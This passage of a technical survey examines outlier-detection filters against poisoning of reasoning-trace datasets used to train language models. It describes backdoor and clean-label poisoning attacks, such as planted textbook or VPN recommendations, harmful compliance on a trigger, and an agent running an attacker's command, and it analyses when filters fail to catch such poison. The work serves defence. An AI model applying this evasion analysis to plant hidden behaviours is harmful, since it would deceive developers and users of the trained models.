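# Statistical outlier detection for poisoned samples in long reasoning traces

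## Poisoned reasoning traces and the task of a filter

Statistical outlier detection finds bad training examples without knowing beforehand what makes them bad. A program gives each example an outlier score, a number that measures how unusual it is, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring examples before training a model on the rest. Researchers have used the method for years against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of a training set so that a model trained on it acquires a behaviour the attacker chose. They developed it mostly on images and short texts, but many language models now learn from reasoning traces, which are much longer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

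### Where the traces come from

A reasoning model writes out a trace of its work before it answers a hard question. It tries an approach, runs into an error, backs up, tries another and checks the result. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces in training data often run to between 4,096 and 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

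In distillation, a developer trains a student model on reasoning traces written by a teacher model, usually a stronger one. The common technique is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question, a trace and a final answer, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability it gives to each next token of the teacher's text. The student learns the teacher's way of working along with its answers, and it can also learn anything else that recurs in the traces.

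Fine-tuning a model to reason better can take surprisingly little data. Foerster and colleagues list results for the public dataset s1K, which has only 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on it raised the score of Qwen 32B, an openly available model, from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same dataset in about three hours and twenty minutes on four graphics processors.

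Many developers download such traces instead of generating their own, often from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and datasets. In January 2026 Chaudhari and colleagues gave these figures for some of the popular collections:

| Dataset | Publisher | Samples | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Open Thoughts | 228,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | Open R1 | 450,000 | 14,000 |
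| OpenMathReasoning | Nvidia | 5.7 million | 12,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | FreedomAI | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| s1K | Simple Scaling | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The sizes are rough. The same paper elsewhere lists the full OpenThoughts collection at 114,000 samples, half the number in the table. Download counts also overstate the number of trained models, since one team may download the same files many times.

An attacker can exploit this habit without access to the developer's systems. In the scenario that Chaudhari and colleagues study, the attacker takes a good dataset, alters about 1% of the traces and uploads the result under a plausible name, without knowing which model the victim will train or with what settings. The victim's benchmarks will not reveal the poisoning. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on one such dataset scored 88.2% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, up from 78.0% before training,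 so the developer has a good reason to keep the dataset.

### Three forms of poison

In the older form, the attacker changes the whole sample by adding a trigger, such as an odd word or phrase, to the question, writing a flawed trace, and supplying the wrong answer that the trace leads to. ShadowCoT, an earlier attack that Foerster and colleagues describe, works this way. Where reference solutions exist, a developer who compares the final answers with them will find these samples. Such solutions are common in mathematics but rare for open-ended advice. Searching the questions for strange strings may also reveal the trigger.

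Clean-label poisoning changes only the reasoning trace, leaving the question and the correct final answer intact. Chaudhari and colleagues took organic chemistry problems from s1K and added praise for a fictional textbook, *The Organic Chemist*, to the reasoning. The trained model then recommended the book to users who asked for study materials, although the training set contained no such requests. They inserted the content in two ways. Concatenation adds a second trace after the original, joined by a bridging phrase, which makes the trace longer and leaves an abrupt change of subject. Merging uses a language model to combine the two traces into one text of normal length. An answer check passes every poisoned sample because every answer is correct. Searching for a trigger string also finds nothing, because the trigger is a topic that only comes up after deployment.

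Foerster and colleagues built a different clean-label attack. They cut off the reasoning on one problem after a few sentences, inserted a claim that the problem is equivalent to another, and continued with the trace for that other problem. They point out that developers can verify questions and answers fairly easily but routinely accept traces full of mistakes and roundabout reasoning, so a planted detour can pass for a natural one. But the attack worked poorly. With the largest number of poisoned samples, the planted detours appeared in 63.75% of the traces on test problems but in only 14% of the final answers. The models often corrected themselves midway or dropped the detour when they began to write the answer.

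So altering a trace does not guarantee control over what the user reads. The textbook attack had an easier goal, because recommending a book does not conflict with anything in the model's earlier training. When Chaudhari and colleagues instead tried to teach the model a false idea about aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry, the attack success rate (the fraction of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour) fell from 79% to 43%.

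In the remaining form, the attacker controls the teacher, for instance through a hidden instruction, and the teacher writes the whole trace. There is therefore no clean original and no point where inserted text begins. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the mechanism in *Phantom Transfer*, using short answers instead of reasoning traces. They told a teacher model to love a certain entity, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They then discarded every answer with a detectable reference to that entity, which left text like "59°" in reply to a temperature conversion. Student models trained on these answers still came to favour the entity, even when the student came from a different company than the teacher. Checking whether the answers are correct would not catch this, because the conversion is correct.

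### What a filter has to do

A filter cannot rely on the answers and has no description of the attack. A program computes an outlier score s(x) for each sample x, the developer picks a threshold τ, and the program deletes every sample with s(x) > τ. The model is then trained on the remaining samples.

The threshold τ is hard to choose. A developer with known poisoned samples could set it where it best separates them from clean ones, but nobody has such samples for an attack they have not yet seen. The developer can instead decide in advance what share of the data to discard, or calibrate on data presumed to be clean. Draganov and colleagues did the latter with a filter based on word frequencies, setting it to flag 5% of the samples in Dolly, a public instruction dataset. This calibration controls how much clean data the filter deletes, provided the new data resembles the old, but it does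 not measure how much poison the filter will catch.

Three quantities describe the outcome. The poison rate, written ε, is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the fraction of poisoned samples that the filter removes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of clean samples that it removes. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 traces contains 10 poisoned ones, and a filter produces these counts:

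| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean traces | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All traces | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Here ε is 10/1,000, or 1%. The TPR is 8/10, or 80%, and the FPR is 99/990, or 10%. Even this good filter deletes about twelve clean traces for every poisoned one it deletes, and that ratio rises as ε falls.

A filter is informative only to the extent that its TPR exceeds its FPR, because deleting samples at random gives the same value for both on average. The perplexity filter that Chaudhari and colleagues tried on their poisoned traces removed 15% of them and 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

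Five families of method supply the score:

- Perplexity filtering runs a language model over each text and flags those with high perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token.
- Embedding-space clustering turns each text into a vector with a separate embedding model and flags vectors that lie far from the rest or in small groups of their own.
- Spectral signatures use the vectors that a trained model computes in a hidden layer, find the direction along which these vary most, and flag the samples that lie furthest out in that direction.
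- Activation clustering divides the same kind of hidden-layer vectors into groups, typically two, and treats an unusually small or compact group as suspect.
- Near-duplicate detection flags texts that are too much alike, often by their Jaccard similarity, the number of short token sequences that two texts share divided by the number found in either.

### How few poisoned samples are enough

In the textbook attack, altering ten of 1,000 traces produced the 79% success rate. Another ten altered chemistry traces made the model recommend a particular VPN in 69% of replies to questions about online privacy. Chaudhari and colleagues also altered 200 of 20,000 programming traces, and the model then imported a bogus library in 98% of web-scraping tasks.

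All of these are poison rates of 1%, but a larger study suggests that the rate may be the wrong quantity to watch. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens, and was intended to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

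The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poison rate was more than twenty times lower.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to distillation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and found that varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had minimal effect on the attack's success rate. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which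 is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and under 0.1% of the largest. The formula they fitted to these runs implies that poisoning a dataset a hundred times larger takes only about five more poisoned samples, though they warn that other formulas would fit the same points.

The number depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. On the 1,000-sample dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the rate. Later training on a hundred samples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour (German questions with English answers) cut its success below 30%. General clean data may do much less. When Chaudhari and colleagues continued training their poisoned model on clean reasoning traces for three epochs (passes through the data), the attack success rate went from 81% to 80%.

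Because an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned samples, a filter can stop it without finding them all, as long as fewer than that number remain. In the pretraining runs, a TPR of 60% would have cut 250 documents to 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who plants 625 documents would still have 250 left after the same filter. The poisoned documents in these runs would also be easy to catch, because half a page of random tokens has very high perplexity. The experiment measures how much poison is enough but does not test how hard more natural poison is to find.

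It is unclear how far the result generalises. In its account of the study, Anthropic described the backdoors as simple and low-stakes and said that larger models or more complex behaviours might follow a different pattern. Results from 2026 are mixed. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number, since 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. This is the clearest counterexample, but the teacher wrote the poisoned samples, and each carries only a faint signal. Clean data would plausibly dilute a faint signal more than a blunt one, such as a fixed trigger followed by gibberish, but neither study tests that explanation.

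Other work is consistent with the idea that small amounts of poison are enough, but does not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that target one kind of task, ten poisoned examples making up 1% of the training set gave an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models, with no consistent relation to model size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs the attacker's command when it meets a certain kind of file path. At a poison rate of 0.1%, and after clean post-training, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Some success remained at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens,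 which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. But all the models in this study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate always changed together.

General damage to a model, by contrast, does seem to grow with the poisoning rate ε. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. When ε is small, quality may therefore fall too little for a developer to notice, even if a backdoor keeps its full strength.

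For reasoning traces, it is still unclear whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate or the number of poisoned traces. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the rate from zero to 2% and saw success climb above 80%, but their dataset had a fixed size, so the rate and the number rose together. If success depends on the rate, an attacker who wants to poison 1% of OpenMathReasoning has to alter 57,000 traces. If it depends on the number, and about 250 is enough for traces as well, ε would be 0.004%, and a filter would have to find 250 traces among 5.7 million.

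## Theory: when poisoned samples stand apart inside a model

A poisoned sample can read like any other and still produce an unusual vector inside a model trained on it. If the model has learned a planted behaviour, it presumably computes something for the poisoned samples that it does not compute for the clean ones, and a filter can look for that difference in the hidden layers. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both published in 2018, do this for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Both methods depend heavily on those labels.

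### Spectral signatures

The attack that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out to stop works on images. The attacker puts a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, on some training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the mark. Their filter runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
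2. Take the samples that share one label and record the vector R(x) that the model computes for each in a late hidden layer.
3. Average these vectors and subtract the mean, R̄, from each.
4. Stack the results into a matrix and compute its top singular vector v, the direction along which the vectors vary most.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction, s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
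6. Delete the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the developer believes could be poisoned, and repeat from step 2 for the next label.
7. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

If each vector had only two numbers, each sample would be a point on a plane. We could project the points onto any line through their centre and measure how widely the projections spread. The singular vector v gives the direction of the line with the widest spread.

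Suppose 950 clean points form a round cloud around the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 50 poisoned points form a similar cloud 11 units higher. The horizontal variance is 1. The poisoned points raise the vertical variance to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 11², or about 6.7, so v points straight up. The mean of all 1,000 points lies at a height of 0.55. A typical clean point, at height 0, scores 0.55² = 0.3, and a typical poisoned point scores (11 − 0.55)² = 109.

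Tran and colleagues also tried the method on the pixels, where the signal was too weak to detect. They argue that training amplifies the signal because the mark alone is enough to determine the label, so a classifier benefits from representing it strongly. Simpler scores did not work well even on the hidden-layer vectors. The clean and poisoned groups overlapped when plotted by vector length or by projection onto a random direction.

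The published tests of the filter used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. With 250 marked images added to one label, the models misclassified 74% to 99.8% of marked test images, depending on the run. The filter removed all 250 in half of the 18 published runs and missed 57 in the worst one. After retraining, the misclassification rate was within about 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained only on clean images.

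Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied label, which is closer to the mixed contents of a reasoning dataset. They merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added marked images of cars to it. The filter still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

### How far apart the groups must be

The theory behind the filter is a lemma about two groups of vectors. Call the clean mean μ_D and the poisoned mean μ_W, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

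‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold separates the groups. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples score above it, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples score below it. In the terms of a filter, the TPR exceeds 1 − ε and the FPR stays under ε. Here ε is the poison rate among the samples with one label.

Taking the square root gives the distance in units of σ:

| Poison rate ε | Distance that guarantees separation |
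|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.0044% (250 of 5.7 million) | 370σ |

The last row uses the 250 poisoned traces in OpenMathReasoning from the end of the previous section. With m poisoned samples among n, the required distance between the groups is σ√(6n/m), so if m stays fixed and the dataset grows a hundredfold, the groups must be ten times further apart. Souly and colleagues found that some attacks need only a near-constant number of samples. For those attacks, a larger dataset makes the guarantee harder to obtain without making the attack much harder.

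The proof begins with the variance of the mixture. Write Δ for the difference between the two means. The covariance matrix of all the samples together is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the two groups. The last term is the extra variance that comes from having two centres, and it is the 5.7 that the poisoned cloud added to the vertical variance in the example.

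The total variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v is at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. Spread within the groups contributes at most σ² of the variance along v, so the rest must come from the difference between the means, and v must point largely along Δ. When ε is small and the lemma's condition holds, the squared distance between the means along v is at least about five-sixths of ‖Δ‖², so the means are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart along v.

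Each group has variance at most σ², so by Chebyshev's inequality, no more than a fraction ε of its samples lie further than σ/√ε from its mean. The two group means are at least 2.2σ/√ε apart, which is more than 2σ/√ε, so a threshold between them can separate the groups except for at most that fraction of each.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter may work well at much shorter distances. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold even for the worst possible distribution. At ε = 1%, one sample in a hundred could lie 10σ from the mean without violating it, whereas in a Gaussian distribution one in a hundred lies beyond 2.6σ. Two round Gaussian clouds only 6σ apart would separate almost perfectly at that poison rate, given enough samples to find the direction that separates them.

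The filter also seems to work in experiments with less separation than the lemma requires. When Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird label, the mean vector moved by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in their 10% runs, the means of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 apart. The top singular value they report for the clean birds implies a largest standard deviation of about 17. The groups were therefore roughly 4σ apart, about half the 8.1σ that the lemma requires at this poison rate. Yet in each of the 18 published runs at 10% with this network design, the filter left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images, although one run with a different design left 23.

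The lemma also describes whole distributions, but a developer has only a sample. A version for finite samples raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires on the order of d·log(n)/ε samples, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, d/ε alone is about 82,000, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label. So the guarantee probably did not cover even the experiments in which the filter succeeded. A developer can infer almost nothing about whether the filter will work from a failure to meet the condition, and cannot check the condition beforehand on real data, because calculating Δ requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

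### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed dividing the samples into groups instead of ranking them along a line, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The developer again trains on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations and handles each label separately. Independent component analysis, which rewrites vectors as combinations of statistically independent parts, reduces each activation vector to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm with k = 2 then splits the samples into two clusters, keeping samples as close as possible to the mean of their own cluster.

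K-means returns two clusters whether or not any poison is present, so the developer needs a way to tell a poisoned split from an arbitrary one. Chen and colleagues tried several:

- Cluster size. Clean labels usually split fairly evenly, with 70 to 30 as the most uneven case. In poisoned labels, the smaller cluster held roughly the poisoned share, often 15%.
- Silhouette score. This measures how much closer the samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean labels scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned labels 0.15 or more, but one poisoned label scored only 0.09, the same as when it was clean.
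- Reclassification. The developer trains another model without the suspect cluster and lets it label the samples left out. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poisoned. This was the most reliable test, and the most expensive.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% when it clustered the raw pixels. In the text experiment, Chen and colleagues took positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, added the string "travelerthehorse" to the end and labelled them negative. The method separated these from the genuine negative reviews without error, in clusters of 479 and 4,798. The silhouette score was 0.30 for the poisoned label and 0.07 for the clean one.

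These were favourable conditions. Every poisoned review contained the same nonsense word and had the wrong label, and poisoned reviews made up about 9% of the reviews with that label. A short calculation suggests that k-means has particular trouble at lower rates. The algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster means. Splitting off the poisoned group reduces it by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Cutting a Gaussian cloud of clean samples in half reduces it by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ², where σ² is the variance in the cloud's widest direction. Splitting off the poisoned group is therefore better only if the groups are more than about 3.7σ apart at ε = 5%, or 8σ at ε = 1%. At 1%, k-means would tend to cut the clean cloud in half even if the poisoned group were 6σ away, well outside that cloud.

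### SPECTRE and the hidden directions

Spectral scoring has a related weakness. If we stretch both clouds from the earlier example sideways until their horizontal standard deviation is 5, the horizontal variance becomes 25. The vertical variance is still 6.7, so v becomes horizontal. The poisoned points now get scores similar to those of the clean points because both groups are spread across the same horizontal range, even though the poisoned points still lie 11 vertical standard deviations above the clean ones.

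According to *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), real poison is often in this position. To correct for this, *SPECTRE* whitens the data before scoring, which means rescaling it so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening divides the horizontal coordinates by 5. The horizontal variance falls to 1, the vertical variance stays at 6.7, and v points up again.

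Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the developer does not know which samples are clean. The covariance of all the points includes the vertical variance that the poison created, so whitening with it would shrink that variance to 1 as well and leave no direction that stands out. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which computes a covariance, discards points that are too extreme for a Gaussian cloud of that shape, and repeats until the remaining points fit.

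The final step scores each sample using a weighted combination of directions instead of the single direction v. This is called the quantum entropy (QUE) score. At one extreme of its setting, the score is the squared length of the whitened vector, and at the other it is the squared projection onto the top direction. An intermediate setting worked best because some attacks spread their signal over several directions. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using the top direction alone missed 118 of them, while the intermediate setting missed none.

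At low poison rates, robust whitening mattered more than any other part of the method. In an attack with one coloured pixel and 125 poisoned images, the method found none without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust version. The table compares the three methods on some of the CIFAR-10 attacks. Each method removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, and the clustering method also had help choosing the right cluster. Attack success is the rate before filtering.

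| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success | Found by spectral signatures | Found by clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Correctly labelled images | 62 | 86% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Three pixels, deer labelled as cars | 125 | 54% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

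The one-pixel rows show a range in which the attack works and spectral signatures fail to stop it. Hayase and colleagues place it between about 64 and 256 poisoned images for this attack. At 125 poisoned images, the filter even helped the attacker. It deleted about 187 clean images and no poisoned ones, and attack success rose from 63% to 83%. At 250, the filter did much worse than Tran and colleagues reported for the same number, which suggests that its performance depends a good deal on the mark and the labels involved.

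The row for correctly labelled images is the closest to clean-label poisoning of traces, and its result is encouraging. The attacker distorted pictures of deer to make them harder to recognise, added a small pattern to the corners and kept the right label. These 62 images made up just over 1% of those with that label, and SPECTRE found them all. However, they all carried the same visible pattern, while the poisoned traces in the textbook attack share no such pattern.

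All three methods fail in the last row. The paper's abstract claims that SPECTRE removes backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but its appendix, which covers more pairs of labels, lists several exceptions. In the exception shown here, the attack still worked 35% of the time after filtering. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested SPECTRE on small synthetic image sets, also found that it worked on only some datasets.

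The guarantee for robust estimation assumes that the clean vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and it requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned fraction. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the vectors down to at most about a hundred dimensions. Even with 20 dimensions and ε = 5%, d²/ε² is 160,000, far more than the 5,000 images they had per label. Some of the same researchers later gave what they describe as the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence, in a simplified setting (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*).

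### Poison that does not stand apart

All of these methods work only if the poisoned vectors differ from the clean ones, which an attacker can try to prevent. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. They then ran spectral scoring on ten pairs of image categories. For each pair, the target category had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores.

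The filter removed no poisoned images for eight of the ten pairs, and removed 55 and 8 for the other two. Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned images on average, so the filter did worse than chance for nine of the ten pairs. The poisoned images must have been nearer to the centre along the top direction than the typical clean image. Saha and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in practice by specifying which category was poisoned.

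They attribute the failure to the lack of separation between the two groups. Their training procedure may have contributed, because they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Training therefore could not reshape the earlier layers to amplify whatever distinguished the poisoned images, and the argument of Tran and colleagues relies on that amplification. The study did not test SPECTRE, which came later and might have done better. Still, it shows that a successful backdoor does not always leave a spectral signature, even at a poison rate of 11%.

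### What changes with reasoning traces

Both 2018 methods compare samples only with others that have the same label. According to Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, such defences assume that at least one label contains a mixture of clean and poisoned samples and that the others are clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), an adaptation to models of program code, also processes each label separately. A dataset of reasoning traces has no such labels. Each trace leads to its own answer, and two traces with the same final answer, such as 12, may have nothing else in common.

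The simplest adaptation is to treat the whole dataset as one label. The directions of greatest variance may then reflect subject matter. Suppose half the traces are about mathematics and half about programming, and the means of the two halves are a distance D apart. This difference contributes a variance of D²/4. If a fraction ε of the traces is poisoned and their mean is a distance ‖Δ‖ from the clean mean, the poison contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If the poison and subject directions are at right angles and everything else is equal, the poison determines the top direction only when ‖Δ‖ is greater than D/(2√(ε(1 − ε))). At ε = 1%, the poisoned mean would have to be about five times as far from the clean mean as the mathematics mean is from the programming mean. With 250 poisoned traces among 5.7 million, the factor is about 75.

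That seems implausible for a trace that differs from a clean one by a few sentences about a textbook, especially if the trace's vector is an average over thousands of tokens. A spectral filter would more likely find a rare but legitimate subject. If 5% of the traces concern organic chemistry, 1% are poisoned, and both groups lie equally far from the rest, the chemistry traces contribute almost five times as much variance as the poisoned ones, and the filter would delete them first.

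The experiments with merged labels do not settle this objection for language models. Besides the "pets" test, Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label, poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and still sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly. They explain that the network never had to learn to tell the 7s, 8s and 9s apart, because these digits shared a label, so their activations stayed close together. This explanation does not carry over to language models, which learn by predicting every next token. A chemistry trace continues differently from a geometry trace, so training favours representations that keep subjects apart. A shared label suppresses this kind of variation in a classifier.

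Whitening could help, since it shrinks any direction in which the clean data vary widely, including the direction from mathematics to programming. But a dataset with many subjects forms many clusters, while the robust estimator assumes a single Gaussian distribution, so it could treat a small clean subject as contamination. SPECTRE also uses labels to locate the attack, by running on each label in turn and picking the one with the highest average score. A single pool of traces doesn't allow an equivalent comparison.

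A developer could instead sort the traces by subject and filter each subject separately. This would work best against an attacker who alters traces in only one subject. If a dataset of 1,000 traces includes 100 on chemistry and the attacker alters ten of those, the poison rate is 1% overall but 10% within chemistry, and the distance in the lemma falls from 24.5σ to 7.7σ. If the attacker spreads the poison evenly across subjects, the rate stays at 1% in each, and the filter has fewer samples per subject to estimate a direction from. The developer would also have to decide how finely to divide the subjects without knowing which division would expose the poison.

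Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both require an estimate of the poison rate, ε, and the published tests generally used the correct value. Both methods delete 1.5 times that share of the dataset, so a developer who assumes 5% poison in 1,000 traces deletes 75. If only ten of the 1,000 are poisoned, at least 65 of the deleted traces are clean, even if the scores rank every poisoned trace at the top. A developer who assumes 0.1% deletes one or two traces and leaves at least eight poisoned ones in place.

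Guo and colleagues point out that the spectral method also does not test whether a dataset is poisoned. It removes the same share of samples from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one. Activation clustering does include such tests, but they have limits too. One judges a cluster by its size, so the developer needs some idea of how large a poisoned cluster could be. Another, reclassification, relies on the retrained model assigning the suspect samples a different label, and traces have no labels.

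The theory applies to the representations of a model that has already learned from the suspect data, so the developer has to train once to find the poison and again to produce a usable model. This is practical for a dataset as small as s1K, where a training run takes a few hours. For millions of traces, it could double the largest part of the cost. A separate embedding model would avoid the extra run, but it has never trained on the poison, so training has not amplified the difference between poisoned and clean traces.

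The second training run should also start from the original model, not the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues studied what happens when developers filter incoming data but keep training the same model. They used federated learning, in which many participants contribute updates to a shared model, and 3% of the participants were malicious. Each defence they compared, including versions of SPECTRE, let a little poison through in each round, and over 12,000 rounds the attack success rate approached 100% against all of them. A developer who adds newly filtered traces to the same student model every month could have a similar problem, although the experiment used images of handwritten characters and no one has shown that the effect is as strong for language models.

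## Calculation: how trace length changes each outlier score

Most outlier scores either average over a whole text or divide a shared part by a total, so a short inserted passage changes the score of a long trace less than that of a short text. The worked examples below use invented inputs to illustrate the size of this difference. Published measurements appear beside them where they exist.

### Perplexity

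A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. A token with probability p has a loss of −ln p, counted in nats, so a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 nats and a probability of 1/1,000 costs 6.9. For a trace of T tokens y₁ to y_T, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) writes perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t)).

Suppose an attacker inserts m of a text's T tokens, and each has a loss δ nats higher than if it were as predictable as the rest. The insertion adds mδ to the total loss and mδ/T to the average, so it multiplies the perplexity by exp(mδ/T). For example, 50 inserted tokens with 3 extra nats each, which makes them about 20 times less probable than usual, add 150 nats to the total. This raises the average loss by 0.75 nats in a 200-token text, which multiplies the perplexity by 2.1, but by only 0.03 nats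 in a 5,000-token trace, which multiplies it by 1.03.

Clean traces differ from each other by much more than the shift from the insertion. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and measured the loss of the traces under Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The average loss ranged from 0.55 nats per token for one teacher to 1.36 for another (perplexities of about 1.7 and 3.9). That gap of 0.8 nats is 27 times the shift from the insertion. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking had similar averages, but swapping one for the other would still move the score by 0.026 nats per token, about as much as the poison does.

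These figures are averages for each teacher. In a dataset that mixes the teachers, individual traces must vary at least as much as the averages, but traces from one teacher could vary less. The three teachers with the shortest traces, at about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, also had the three highest losses. A perplexity filter on a mixed dataset would probably delete their terse traces first. In one clean trace, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?", and those nine tokens had a total loss of 51 nats.

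A longer text gives a steadier average, which recovers some of the signal. If token losses varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over T tokens would have a standard deviation of 2/√T. The insertion would then raise the average by 5.3 standard deviations in the 200-token text and 1.1 in the 5,000-token trace. In this best case, the signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. Differences between teachers or subjects don't average out within a trace, so relative to those differences, the signal is inversely proportional to the length itself.

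The assumption of three extra nats per token also favors the filter. A passage written by a language model is fluent, and only the first few tokens after a change of subject may have a high loss. Repetition lowers the loss further. Yang and colleagues also measured the loss when the scoring model could see only the last several sentences instead of the whole trace so far. For traces from Qwen-3-8B, the average rose from 0.65 to 1.16 nats per token, so seeing the earlier text had lowered the loss by about half a nat per token. The fourth mention of a fictional textbook would presumably have a lower loss than the first.

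Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. In *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), four Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters scored the same set of reasoning texts, and their average perplexities ranged from 1.4 to 2.0. This difference of 0.36 nats per token is 12 times the shift from the insertion. If changing the model shifts all traces' scores together, their ranking may stay the same, but a fixed threshold will no longer work.

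One remedy is to score a trace in segments. A window that contains only inserted tokens has the full 3-nat increase, which multiplies its perplexity by about 20. But clean traces also have local peaks. *OPERA* (2026) computed perplexity in 25-token windows along reasoning traces and found a low, stable median, with peaks at words such as "but" and "wait". Many of these peaks were in the first 2,500 tokens, and the variance grew again beyond about 12,500 tokens. *OPERA* marked peaks only at words from a list chosen beforehand, so there may be other peaks.

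### Pooled representations

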